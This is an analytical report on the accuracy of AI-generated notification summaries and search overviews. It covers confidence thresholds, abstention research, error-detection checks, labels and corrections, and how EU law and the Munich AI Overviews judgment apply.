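These cases suggest setting standards by benefit, harm and catch rate rather than by whether the user asked for the output. In practice, though, the company that makes the product would have to estimate these values, and it could justify almost any feature by choosing a low value for harm. A fixed rule that notification summaries must meet a higher standard than chat answers is cruder, but outsiders can check whether a company has followed it. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the stricter standard to unprompted output by default and require evidence for exceptions such as safety warnings.

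Another argument for a separate standard is based on consent. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has chosen to take a risk, while someone whose phone rewrites a newspaper's alert may not know there is a risk. The formula counts a harm the same way regardless of who chose to risk it. But many people who use chatbots have only a vague idea of how often chatbots are wrong, and a person whom an AI falsely describes as arrested has not consented in either case. The argument is therefore a better reason to require that people knowingly turn a feature on than to require any particular accuracy figure.

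### What an average accuracy figure hides

The threshold applies to each output, so a company could report that 95% of its summaries are correct and still show many that it should have withheld. If a system assigns nine summaries a 99% probability of being correct and the tenth a 59% probability, the average is 95%, but the company should still withhold the tenth in every unprompted case in the table.

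The average also treats all errors as equally bad. The next table keeps the values for the less useful unprompted output (B = 0.2, c = 0.05, A = 0.1) and changes only the harm.

| Possible error | H | Threshold | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's joke loses its point | 0.1 | 66% | 34% |
| The wrong time for a casual coffee | 1 | 91% | 9% |
| The wrong time to collect a child from school | 10 | 99% | 1% |
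| A doctor's instruction loses the word "not" | 100 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Suppose two phones each get 50 of 1,000 summaries wrong. On the first, all the errors are like the coffee, while on the second, five are like the doctor's instruction and the rest are like the coffee. The phones are equally accurate, but the second phone's errors do about 11 times as much harm. A phone maker can't know in advance exactly how much harm an error would do, but it can recognize a message from a clinic or a news alert about a named person and require more confidence for those.

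Accuracy also differs between topics. If a phone summarizes 900 delivery notices with 99% accuracy and 100 news alerts with 60% accuracy, its average is again about 95%, even though 40% of its news summaries are wrong. Similarly, an average could look good because most users write in English, even if the model is less reliable in other languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested how many questions models could answer in African languages while keeping their error rate no higher than in English. Recalibrating confidence scores separately for each language made the scores more accurate, but did not let the models answer more questions within that limit. The paper also cites research in which a single confidence threshold let through more requests in English than in other languages.

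Errors that many people share are harder to correct than the same number of scattered errors. Suppose 100 people work in an office, and each person's phone gets 5% of news summaries wrong. If every phone makes different mistakes, about 95 people have a correct version of any given story, and the other five will probably hear it from them. If every phone makes the same mistakes, all 100 people get a false version of one story in 20, and hearing it from a colleague makes it seem more credible. The average accuracy is the same in both cases, but people catch fewer of the errors when they share them. News summaries are especially prone to shared errors because a publisher sends the same alert to everyone and many phones use the same model. The harm to the person in the story also grows with the number of readers.

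Finally, an accuracy figure needs a comparison with the original text, which may itself be wrong. Suppose 99.5% of a publisher's alerts are true and a phone summarizes 98% of alerts faithfully. About 97.5% of the summaries are true. Turning the feature off would eliminate only about two percentage points of the remaining 2.5%, because the phone would still display the publisher's own false alerts. People also misread originals. If people who skim long messages misunderstand 3% of them, a summarizer that misleads them 2% of the time reduces the number of mistakes.

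### Trading coverage for accuracy

Abstention, or withholding the least certain outputs, lowers the error rate but also reduces "coverage", the share of outputs that a system still shows. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when a classifier should refuse to decide because an error would be worse than a refusal.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) measured the trade-off with 12 versions of four open models that have 3 to 8 billion parameters, about the size that runs on a phone. Each version answered 500 short factual questions from memory. In a separate chat, Moon asked the model whether its answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert its response into a probability that the answer was correct. A filter outside the model showed only the answers whose probability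 was above a chosen cutoff. The first row and the last column are calculated from Moon's results.

| Confidence required | Questions answered | Answers correct | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | about 47% | about 530 |
| 50% | 46% | 71% | about 135 |
| 75% | 17% | 82% | about 30 |
| 90% | 4% | 89% | about 4 |

The strictest filter removed more than 99% of the wrong answers, but it also removed most of the correct ones. An accuracy of 89% would be high enough for the requested cases in the first table but too low for both unprompted ones. These questions were hard for such small models, so coverage would probably be higher for summaries, where the model is given the source text.

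Better confidence estimates can improve coverage and accuracy together. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B. On one set of trivia questions, the selector showed 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A simpler filter that relied on the model's own judgment showed 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), which concerns models that work from retrieved documents, reports a milder trade-off between coverage and accuracy. When 12 models kept the most confident 80% of their predictions, 88.8% were correct. Keeping only the most confident half raised this to 94.3%.

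Asking a model to check itself does not always help. According to *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking cut one model's error rate on science questions from 36.9% to 27.1% when it answered 80% of them. On a test built around common misconceptions, the improvement was smaller and a simpler measure of confidence did better. Self-checking can do harm if the model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

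OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that models guess partly because standard training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test counts only correct answers, a model can gain points by guessing but not by saying "I don't know". The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model in each question how confident it must be to answer. It adds that if this threshold is unstated, no single model can be best for every purpose unless it is always right. A chatbot and a lock screen could therefore need different thresholds even if they use the same model.

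Moon's results suggest that a phone maker could not solve the problem by telling a small model to write a summary only when it is 99% sure. When the prompt told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the share of questions they declined rose from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. Larger models respond more to the threshold. In an earlier test that Moon describes, four leading models declined more questions as it rose, though at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that declined everything.

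Current models vary widely in how they handle questions they can't answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, the highest share of any model. Its overall score implies that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves most of the rest unanswered, so about 87% of the answers it gives are correct. Of the questions that Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer to only 4%. The rate for the much smaller LFM3-1.7B is 8%, which suggests that a model can avoid wrong answers without having much factual knowledge. However, a model that declined every question would score 0%, so this rate means little without the number of questions the model answered.

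Filters also fail when the material changes. Moon set a filter with a 75% cutoff using one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, where fewer than 75% of the answers it let through were correct. On a second set of questions, 43% of the answers that Terven and colleagues' selector showed were wrong, and showing nothing would have been better. A phone maker would therefore need to test its filter on realistic messages, and test it again when people start writing about new things.

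Mozannar and colleagues didn't need hand-labeled answers because they predicted whether programmers would accept a suggestion. In a test on past data, they could have hidden 25.3% of Copilot's suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. But acceptance is a poor substitute for correctness when people believe false text. If a phone learned from its owner's behavior, the false text "Netanyahu arrested" would count as a success if the owner read it and moved on. Relying on acceptance can also favor suggestions that are too short. When the researchers used predicted acceptance to choose between longer and shorter versions of a solution, a tiny fragment often scored highest because it contained less to reject.

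Showing that a filter meets a 99% standard takes a fairly large sample. Even if 100 summaries contain no errors, the true error rate could easily be 2%. It takes about 300 correct summaries in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) presents a filter that estimates the error rate among the answers users would see, adds a margin for chance, and uses the least strict cutoff that still meets the limit. A phone maker would need a separate sample for each kind of message that has its own threshold, and the serious messages that need the strictest threshold are rare, which makes them the hardest to collect in such numbers.

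## Tests of labels, links and other safeguards

A phone maker can filter out doubtful summaries by comparing each one with its source before showing it, rather than asking a model how confident it is. If this check fails, a label or an extra step may make the reader more careful, and a correction may undo some of the harm.

### Checks before display

An automatic support check looks for statements in a summary that the source does not support. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes several methods: comparing the two texts directly, turning the summary into questions and checking whether the source gives the same answers, and asking a language model to act as judge. The judge in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) receives a financial text, a list of its key facts and a summary. It looks for ten kinds of error, including swapped names and dropped qualifiers, and explains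 each error it finds with reference to the source.

If the question method checked the summary "Netanyahu arrested", one question would be who was arrested. The summary's answer is "Netanyahu", but the newspaper's alert has no answer because it mentions only a warrant, so the method would flag the summary. The same method could pass a summary that calls an unsafe hotel "spotless", because no question drawn from the summary would be about safety.

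Checks also flag good summaries by mistake. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) compared a check that judged a set of summaries in 10 minutes with others that took about 11 hours. The table applies two of its results to 10,000 hypothetical phone summaries, 500 of them wrong.

| Check | Errors caught | Good summaries flagged | Summaries still shown | Error rate among those shown |
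|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 5.0% |
| Fast | 161 | 1,957 | 7,882 | 4.3% |
| Slow | 405 | 5,377 | 4,218 | 2.3% |

The slow check ran on an older model with seven billion parameters, and a current one would probably do better. Even so, many false flags are acceptable on a phone, because it can still show the original message. A check that rewrites the summary could also change its meaning. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) recommends changing only the unsupported claims, since a heavier rewrite could turn a story about a regulatory risk into one about a passing market fluctuation.

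A check that works on one kind of text may fail on another. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested checks on short highlights of hotel descriptions and reviews. Simple measures such as counting shared words did better than most trained checkers on unfamiliar material. Language models used as judges marked too many or too few errors, depending on the model.

### Why omissions get past the checks

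Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI judges on clinical notes like those that ambient scribes draft. Clinicians request such notes, but this matters little here because the study tested the checking software, not readers. The researchers removed a known fact from 298 notes and added or altered content in 202 others. Eight judge designs then scored each flawed note and its intact version. They told the two apart 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

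Rewording the judge's instructions did not solve the problem, because a model asked "is anything missing?" has no text to examine. Listing the facts in the conversation first and then looking for each one in the note helped. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones.

A notification summary would always fail a check for omitted facts, because it is supposed to leave out nearly everything. The software would instead have to identify the facts that matter. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same details, the grades matched barely more often than chance until the researchers gave the models written rules.

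In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026) instead trained a detector on summaries that clinicians had written before AI tools were common, so that it learned which sentences clinicians keep. Two clinicians reviewed its results for 25 hospital admissions. The detector found an average of 5.6 important omissions per AI summary that at least one clinician confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a set of prompted language models. Editors' headlines could provide a similar record for news, but no comparable collection exists of private messages that people have summarized by hand.

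Another method tests whether a summary includes a fact by changing that fact in the source. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) replaces one fact, for example turning "three quarters" of schools into "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the same summary. The more the probability falls, the more likely the summary is to contain the fact. On 80 pairs of summaries, the method scored 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, and the best method that only compared texts scored 0.64. But the probability also changed when the researchers merely reworded the fact, and after they allowed for this the score fell to about 0.6. The method also requires someone to choose which fact to test.

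Omissions are easier to find when a summary must cover a fixed list of items. Schott and colleagues asked two models to summarize the top five results for each of ten academic searches and to cite every result. The summaries appeared on the results page without a separate request. Three raters judged five of GPT-4o mini's ten summaries and two of Llama 4 Scout's ten to be fully correct. The researchers grouped the errors into six categories and proposed five safeguards but did not test them.

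| Error | Summaries affected, both models | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or inaccurate description | 6 | None aimed directly at it |
| Wrong or invented study number | 4 | Look the number up in a database; have a second model check it |
| Guess about how a result relates to the search | 3 | Stricter instructions |
| Missing result | 2 | Count the results before display; have a second model check coverage |
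| Unrelated studies grouped together | 2 | Stricter instructions |
| Formatting or language fault | 2 | Templates and sample summaries |

The most common error, a description that the abstract does not support, has no safeguard of its own. Software can easily verify a study number or count five results, but deciding whether an abstract supports a description requires judgment, and support checks are often wrong about this.

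### Excluding topics and using human reviewers

If the software can recognize a sensitive topic, excluding that topic prevents all summary errors about it but also removes all useful summaries. Apple's 2025 suspension applied to summaries by type of app, which is simple and reliable. It would not have covered a text message in which a friend passed on the same news or a clinic changed a patient's dose.

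Human reviewers may notice omissions that AI judges miss. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. But the team also audited 98 notes written by clinicians, and every one differed from the recorded conversation in at least one way that mattered, most often because a fact was missing. A newsroom could avoid much of this checking by writing a very short version of each alert itself for phones to show unchanged.

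### Notices on text that readers did not request

*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tracked people's eyes as they read short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles without an AI notice. Half then saw a one-line notice above each article, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other half saw a paragraph that also mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors.

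People looked at a page with a one-line notice for about 19% longer than at one with a detailed notice, and about 10% longer than at one with no notice. The difference between the one-line notice and no notice was reliable only for lifestyle articles. Participants rated their workload at about 9 points out of 30 in all three conditions. The researchers suggest that readers learn from a short notice that AI was involved but not how, so they search the article for signs of it. But different people saw the two kinds of notice, and only 30 participants had usable eye-tracking data, so slower readers in one group could account for part of the gap between the two notices.

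The study did not measure whether readers found any errors, so longer looking is not evidence that they found more. Someone could stare at "Netanyahu arrested" for a minute without learning that the original alert mentioned a warrant. A label can also make readers doubt true and false text equally. Prajod and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate whether or not they were true. If 50 of 1,000 summaries were wrong, and a label led readers to reject 10% of all summaries regardless of accuracy, they would reject five false summaries and 95 true ones.

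Many people may not read the label. Six of the original 40 participants said they had missed or skipped a notice in at least one session, although the researchers had told them to read it. The analysis excluded these six. Six others said people would probably skip the detailed version, as they do with cookie banners.

General warnings of the kind that Apple shows at set-up have done no better. Emily Spearing, who also led the experiment on AI-written police reports, tested one in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025). In the first of two experiments, 603 Americans read either an unrelated article or a one-sided ChatGPT article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some then saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important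 info." They agreed with the article's claims about as much as people who saw no disclaimer. By a calculation from the published test statistics, the article's influence was about 10% smaller with the disclaimer, a difference that could be due to chance. A longer passage explaining why AI text can be wrong made people trust AI less in general but did not reliably reduce this article's influence.

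A disclaimer may reassure people. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), one participant said it increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Participants rated the influence of an AI disclaimer at 3.11 when it was in a banner at the top and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. These ratings are weak evidence about what disclaimers do, since people gave a similar rating to a disclaimer they had not seen.

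### Links, highlighting and extra steps for requested advice

Researchers have tested most other safeguards on people who were using an AI to complete a task. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review this work and distinguish between suspecting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which researchers often confuse. Most studies measured only reliance, but a person may suspect an error and rely on the answer anyway, or check it and find nothing.

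Source links did relatively well. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues that the review covers, people relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources. Explanations made them rely more on right and wrong answers alike. The review suggests that a link makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation makes it feel complete. Links only help if people use them, and Pew's panel clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview.

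Highlighting the words a model is unsure of gave mixed results. In a study of 400 people, Bo and colleagues compared highlighting, a permanent disclaimer and advice that left users to work out the final answer. Each method reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the test, but the methods generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. More specific information looks promising, since Cabrera and colleagues found that people caught more errors when they knew where a system tended to fail. A news summary might carry a note that the software often confuses accusations with convictions, but no one has tested such a note on phones.

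Required steps made participants in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues rely less on wrong AI suggestions, but those participants could examine a photograph before they saw the suggestion. A phone owner who waits 30 seconds for a summary can examine only the original message, which takes less time to read than the wait.

For most notifications, an extra step would therefore make a summary not worth showing. In the earlier worked example, a less useful summary was worth 0.2 to its reader and took 0.1 in attention. If an extra tap raised that to 0.2, even a perfect summary would not be worth showing. When an error could do serious harm, showing the original at once makes more sense. An extra step suits an agent that is about to spend money, because the purchase is rare and the user has to make a decision anyway. For AI Overviews, a "show answer" button would turn unprompted output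 into requested output. The film experiments suggest that this would help mainly because people would see fewer wrong answers.

### How people respond when an AI stays silent

An AI that sometimes withholds advice can change how people treat the advice they still receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. For each, they picked an option, saw a message from the AI and could then change their choice. One group always received advice, while the other twice saw "No advice available" instead. The researchers told the second group that the AI advised when its input would be beneficial, but actually chose at random when it would withhold advice.

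Both groups received sound advice on the last two decisions. The table shows the share of those decisions in which people switched to the AI's recommendation.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial skill | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

Abstention affected confident and less confident participants differently. That difference is statistically reliable, although the five-point fall among the less confident group could be due to chance. Constant advice seems to have tired the confident participants. On questions they had first answered wrongly, their acceptance of the advice fell from 57% to 41% over the session, while it rose slightly among those whose AI sometimes abstained. The researchers attribute the effect to lower mental effort, but they estimate that this explains only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage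 points.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. A phone's filter will let some false summaries through, and if owners trust the remaining summaries more, they may catch fewer of those errors. The experiment found no sign that abstention raised confident participants' trust in the AI's recommendations. But they were making a decision that the advice addressed, and they saw an explicit message when it was missing. A phone that abstains shows an ordinary alert, so its owner may not realize that a summary was withheld.

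### Corrections after display

Withdrawing a feature prevents new errors but does not help people who have already read the old ones. To reach them, a company must learn of the error, find out who was shown it and send a correction that people read and believe.

Readers often don't know enough to spot errors and report them. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) describes an older woman whose son received AI summaries of her week based on sensor data. One summary said that she had taken a nap when she was at the doctor's. Her son had no way of knowing that this was false, but she noticed, corrected it in a message to him and emailed him as well. At first she enjoyed catching mistakes, but she grew frustrated as they continued. People and publishers that a summary misrepresents need their own way to complain, because a reporting button on the reader's phone would not help them.

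A log on each phone could help corrections reach the right readers without sending private messages to the company. The log would keep recent summaries beside the original alerts. The company would send all phones a correction for a news alert, and only phones that had displayed the false summary would show the correction.

News apps have sent corrections as notifications for at least a decade. Full Fact's *Is the Guardian the first news app to send push notifications* (2015) reported that the Guardian had sent one to fix a typo in an earlier notification, and a reader said that the Irish broadcaster RTÉ had sent corrections too. News Co/Lab's *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019) found little recent research on how news organizations handle corrections. The best evidence on whether correcting an alert would work therefore comes from experiments on headlines and articles.

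Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025, *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*) showed people false headlines, corrected some of them and asked how accurate the headlines seemed, first immediately and then after a week (351 people) or a month (369 people). Belief fell after a correction and later rose again, but it stayed lower than for uncorrected headlines. Belief rose most when people forgot that a headline had been corrected.

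Corrections lasted best when they showed both the false detail and the true one. This is reassuring, because repeating a false claim can make it more familiar, and *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* explains how people may remember a claim after forgetting where it came from. A correction to an alert could therefore say, "We reported that Netanyahu was arrested. He was not, but a court issued a warrant." But participants saw the two-part corrections for 16 seconds and the others for eight, so the extra time may have helped, and few people look at a notification for that long.

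Spearing and colleagues' second experiment gives a rough estimate of how much influence remains after an immediate correction. It had 620 participants and used a new article with invented experts and statistics. Some participants read a warning about AI text beforehand, some a correction afterwards, and some both. The shares in the table are calculated from the published test statistics.

| What people read besides the article | Share of the article's influence that remained |
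|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Warning before it | about 70%, but the reduction could be due to chance |
| Correction after it | about 57% |
| Both | about 24%, which could be zero |

The correction was a statement that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. It did not rebut each argument. Spearing and colleagues note that more detailed corrections usually work better, so a plain statement that a man was not arrested might remove more than 43% of the influence. A phone could also show both a warning and a correction, although the warning in this experiment was 301 words long.

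False claims about people may be a special case. According to *Did he or didn't he?*, studies have found mixed results on whether a retracted allegation continues to affect how people see the person. One explanation is that the allegation does so only when it fits what else people know. If so, the effect of "Netanyahu arrested" would be hard to erase, because the court had issued a warrant for his arrest.

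The benefit of a correction also depends on how many people read it. If 60% of the people who saw a false alert read the correction, and the correction removes 43% of the alert's influence on them, about three quarters of the alert's total influence remains.

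## What laws and company rules require

As of late 2026, several laws and court decisions in Europe apply to AI text that users did not ask for. They deal mostly with labels, publishers' control over their pages, and liability for false statements about someone. None of the main ones sets a maximum error rate for a notification summary or an AI Overview.

| Rule | Accuracy standard | Disclosure | Who can refuse | What happens after an error |
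|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Tests against thresholds that the company chooses | Instructions for businesses that use the system | Nobody | Complaint to a regulator |
| EU AI Act, transparency duties (since August 2026) | None | Notices, labels and machine-readable marks | Nobody | Complaint to a regulator |
| EU Digital Services Act | None, but the largest services must reduce systemic risks | None for a single AI text | Nobody | Hosts have a limited shield from liability |
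| UK requirement for Google Search (June 2026) | None | Clear and accurate attribution | Publishers | Nothing for the reader |
| Munich judgment on AI Overviews (May 2026) | None, since one false statement is enough | Links are no defense | Nobody | Google must stop making the statement |
| Apple's and Google's phone settings | No stated figure | Varies by product | The phone's owner | Nothing for the reader |

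### Why the human-oversight article misses phones

Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers only high-risk systems, requires companies to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It specifically mentions automation bias. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, that an independent body must check under EU product law. It can also serve a use listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing.

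A summary of a family chat fits neither description. The same model could be high-risk in a recruitment program that summarizes job applications. The program's maker might argue that it is exempt because it only does preparatory work for a human decision, but that exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people. The Act's oversight requirements therefore depend on the decision a text feeds into, and someone casually reading a news alert isn't making such a decision.

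The EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The law ruled out some arguments for treating phone features as high-risk. A system that only provides convenience or user assistance unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Needing an independent check solely because of radio interference or similar risks doesn't make a product high-risk either. This matters for smartphones because they are radio equipment.

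The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules. The rules for the listed uses were due in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Article 14 therefore does not bind the makers of recruitment software, one of the listed uses, until December 2027.

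The high-risk chapter contains something close to a reliability threshold. Companies must test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. They choose the thresholds themselves but must do so before testing. No rule requires this much for phone summaries.

The European Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, but only within the areas the list already covers. News summaries for the general public would fit some of the criteria it must consider well, such as how many people a system affects and how easily anyone can correct its results. But they don't obviously belong to any of the listed areas, so adding them would probably take a new law.

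### What the transparency duties cover

Article 50 of the AI Act covers ordinary consumer products and has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain it with many examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. They don't discuss notification summaries or AI Overviews by name, so the table applies their general tests to both.

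| Output | Must the provider tell people they are dealing with an AI? | Must the text carry a machine-readable mark? | Must readers see a label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification summary | Probably not | Yes, unless it is too short | Unclear |
| AI Overview | Probably | Yes | Unclear |
| AI-written headline in a news feed | Probably not | Yes, unless it is too short | Probably, on matters of public interest |
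| Message from a personal agent | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent publishes it |

The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI applies to systems that interact with them, meaning that information can pass both ways. The person doesn't have to start the exchange, so an agent such as Muse or a Dot falls under the duty when it makes an unrequested suggestion. It must also identify itself at key steps, such as when it asks for authorization or reports back. A notification summary allows no reply, and the guidelines exclude systems whose output the user can only look at. They also exclude text auto-completion, even though biased writing suggestions shifted people's opinions in experiments.

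According to the guidelines, the duty to disclose that a system is AI is meant to prevent overreliance and help people decide how far to trust what they read. It is odd, then, that the duty covers chatbots but not alerts, even though people can't question an alert as they can a chatbot.

The marking duty is wider. Providers must add a mark that software can read, and the guidelines list AI summaries of text among the outputs that need one. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Very short outputs, such as single words, captions and interface labels, are exempt. The guidelines don't specify whether this exemption covers a short output that makes a complete claim, such as "Netanyahu arrested".

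Even where the duty applies, a mark does little for the reader. The provider must make a detection tool available, but the phone's owner would have to suspect the alert and run it through the tool. They would then learn that an AI wrote the text, which Apple's label, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", already states.

Organizations must visibly label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The guidelines give the example of a newspaper's website showing an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. They exclude a news summary that a chatbot writes for the one user who prompted it. A phone's news summary falls between these two cases. Only one person sees each copy, which suggests it isn't published, but nobody prompted it, and a million phones may show nearly the same summary of the same alert.

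A rewritten headline in Google's Discover feed is a clearer case, because many unrelated people can see it. A title such as "US reverses foreign drone ban" plainly concerns public affairs. If Google shows such titles to readers in the EU, a disclosure behind a "See more" button may not be enough, because the European Commission does not accept information that is easy to overlook or sits under layers of menus.

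Under Article 50, text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include fact-checking, so accuracy is a condition of the exemption. The exemption ends if an AI rewrites the text after the editor has approved it, so a newsroom's approval of its own alert doesn't cover a phone's AI rewrite of it. The newsroom doesn't owe readers a label for the rewrite either, because it doesn't control the phone's software.

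### The argument that Apple's model has further duties

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. AI Forensics, whose audit found that Apple's model invents stereotyped details, argues that the model is large enough to count as one, and that its reach could even place it in the "systemic risk" category, which carries the heaviest duties. According to The Decoder's account of the audit, Apple has not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models but benefits from a two-year transition period. The Decoder's article contains no reply from Apple.

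The first half of the argument is stronger. Apple offers the model to outside developers for many purposes, and a model can be general-purpose without being near the frontier.

The model's small size is an obstacle to the claim about systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with three billion parameters would therefore reach the limit only after more than 500 trillion tokens, an implausible amount for a phone model. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit, and may consider the number of users among other factors. But the Act ties systemic risk to unusually strong capabilities, so AI Forensics would have to show that a weak model on hundreds of millions of devices poses the kind of danger the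 category is meant to cover.

The transition period runs to August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, but Apple introduced a successor to the model in 2026. If the successor counts as a new model, Apple's duties for it may already apply.

The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and summarize its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. An assessment might reveal the stereotypes that AI Forensics found. But Apple could meet all of these duties without committing to an error rate for its summaries, so readers would still have no guarantee of accuracy.

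### Search engines under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, also requires the largest services, including Google Search, to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections and public debate. The European Commission notes that AI-generated content can contribute to these risks and that machine-readable marks may help the services find it.

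The DSA's risk duties would cover an AI Overview that gave millions of voters the wrong polling day, but not one that gave the wrong year for a museum's opening, however often it appeared. The duties also have little bearing on a model that summarizes private messages on somebody's phone, because the DSA's platform rules concern services that spread information to the public.

The DSA matters more for liability. Under it, a company that only stores other people's content is generally not liable for that content until the company learns it is illegal. The central question in the best-documented court case so far was whether an AI Overview is other people's content.

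### The Munich judgment

In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, a regional court in Munich considered two AI Overviews about a publishing house. They appeared in January for searches that combined the firm's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. One overview answered "Yes" and described the firm as known for dubious business practices. It listed supposed features of the scam, including subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers what to do.

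The overview's first source, a law firm's warning about a different company, didn't mention the publisher, and none of the linked pages connected the two. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. The address they emailed could not process the complaint, so they sent it again through an online form. A similar overview was still appearing on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the other company.

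The court found that the overviews were Google's own statements, because Google's AI had written them in its own words, organized them under its own headings and added claims that no source had made. It rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying information from third parties and so was liable only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. Google therefore could not use either the DSA's protection for hosts or the lighter rules that German courts apply to ordinary search results.

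Those lighter rules exist because people need search engines to use the internet, and a search engine can't check every page it lists. The court found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews, since people can search without them and Google can compare an overview with its source pages. This case was easy to check that way because the main source was about somebody else. Automatic checks are much worse at detecting that an overview has left out a fact.

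Google's lawyers also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. In response, the court applied a doctrine from German press law that protects people against misleading front pages. Some readers see only the headline, so a publisher is responsible for a headline that makes a complete statement by itself, even if the article corrects it. Courts had already extended this doctrine to teasers on websites and in apps. The overview also made a complete statement by itself, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

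This description of readers matches Pew's browsing records, in which people rarely clicked an overview's sources. The doctrine would also apply to "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", because it is a complete statement and appeared under the BBC's name. But the judgment concerns AI Overviews, and a phone maker could point to different facts, such as a setting that the owner had turned on.

The court prohibited eight of the ten statements that the parent company had challenged, set a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs. The ruling was an interim injunction, so it stopped the statements but awarded no damages. Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW that Google said it would appeal and that the ruling was not yet final in June 2026.

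The Munich judgment binds only the parties, and other courts may reason differently. The court left open whether Google must check an AI overview before anyone complains, because this publisher had complained twice. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, compares the judgment with a second German decision on AI output. It finds that both courts asked whether the output was the provider's own statement but took different approaches. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood in the Munich case ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

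Liability of this kind also does not depend on an error rate, so Google would have lost over these statements even if every other overview that day had been correct. The risk of liability gives Google a reason to be careful with claims about named companies and people, but very little reason to correct a museum's opening year, because that error defames nobody. Such liability also does not help a reader who believed the overview and bought a book elsewhere. The AI Act offered the publisher no alternative, since the court read it as allowing only a complaint to a regulator.

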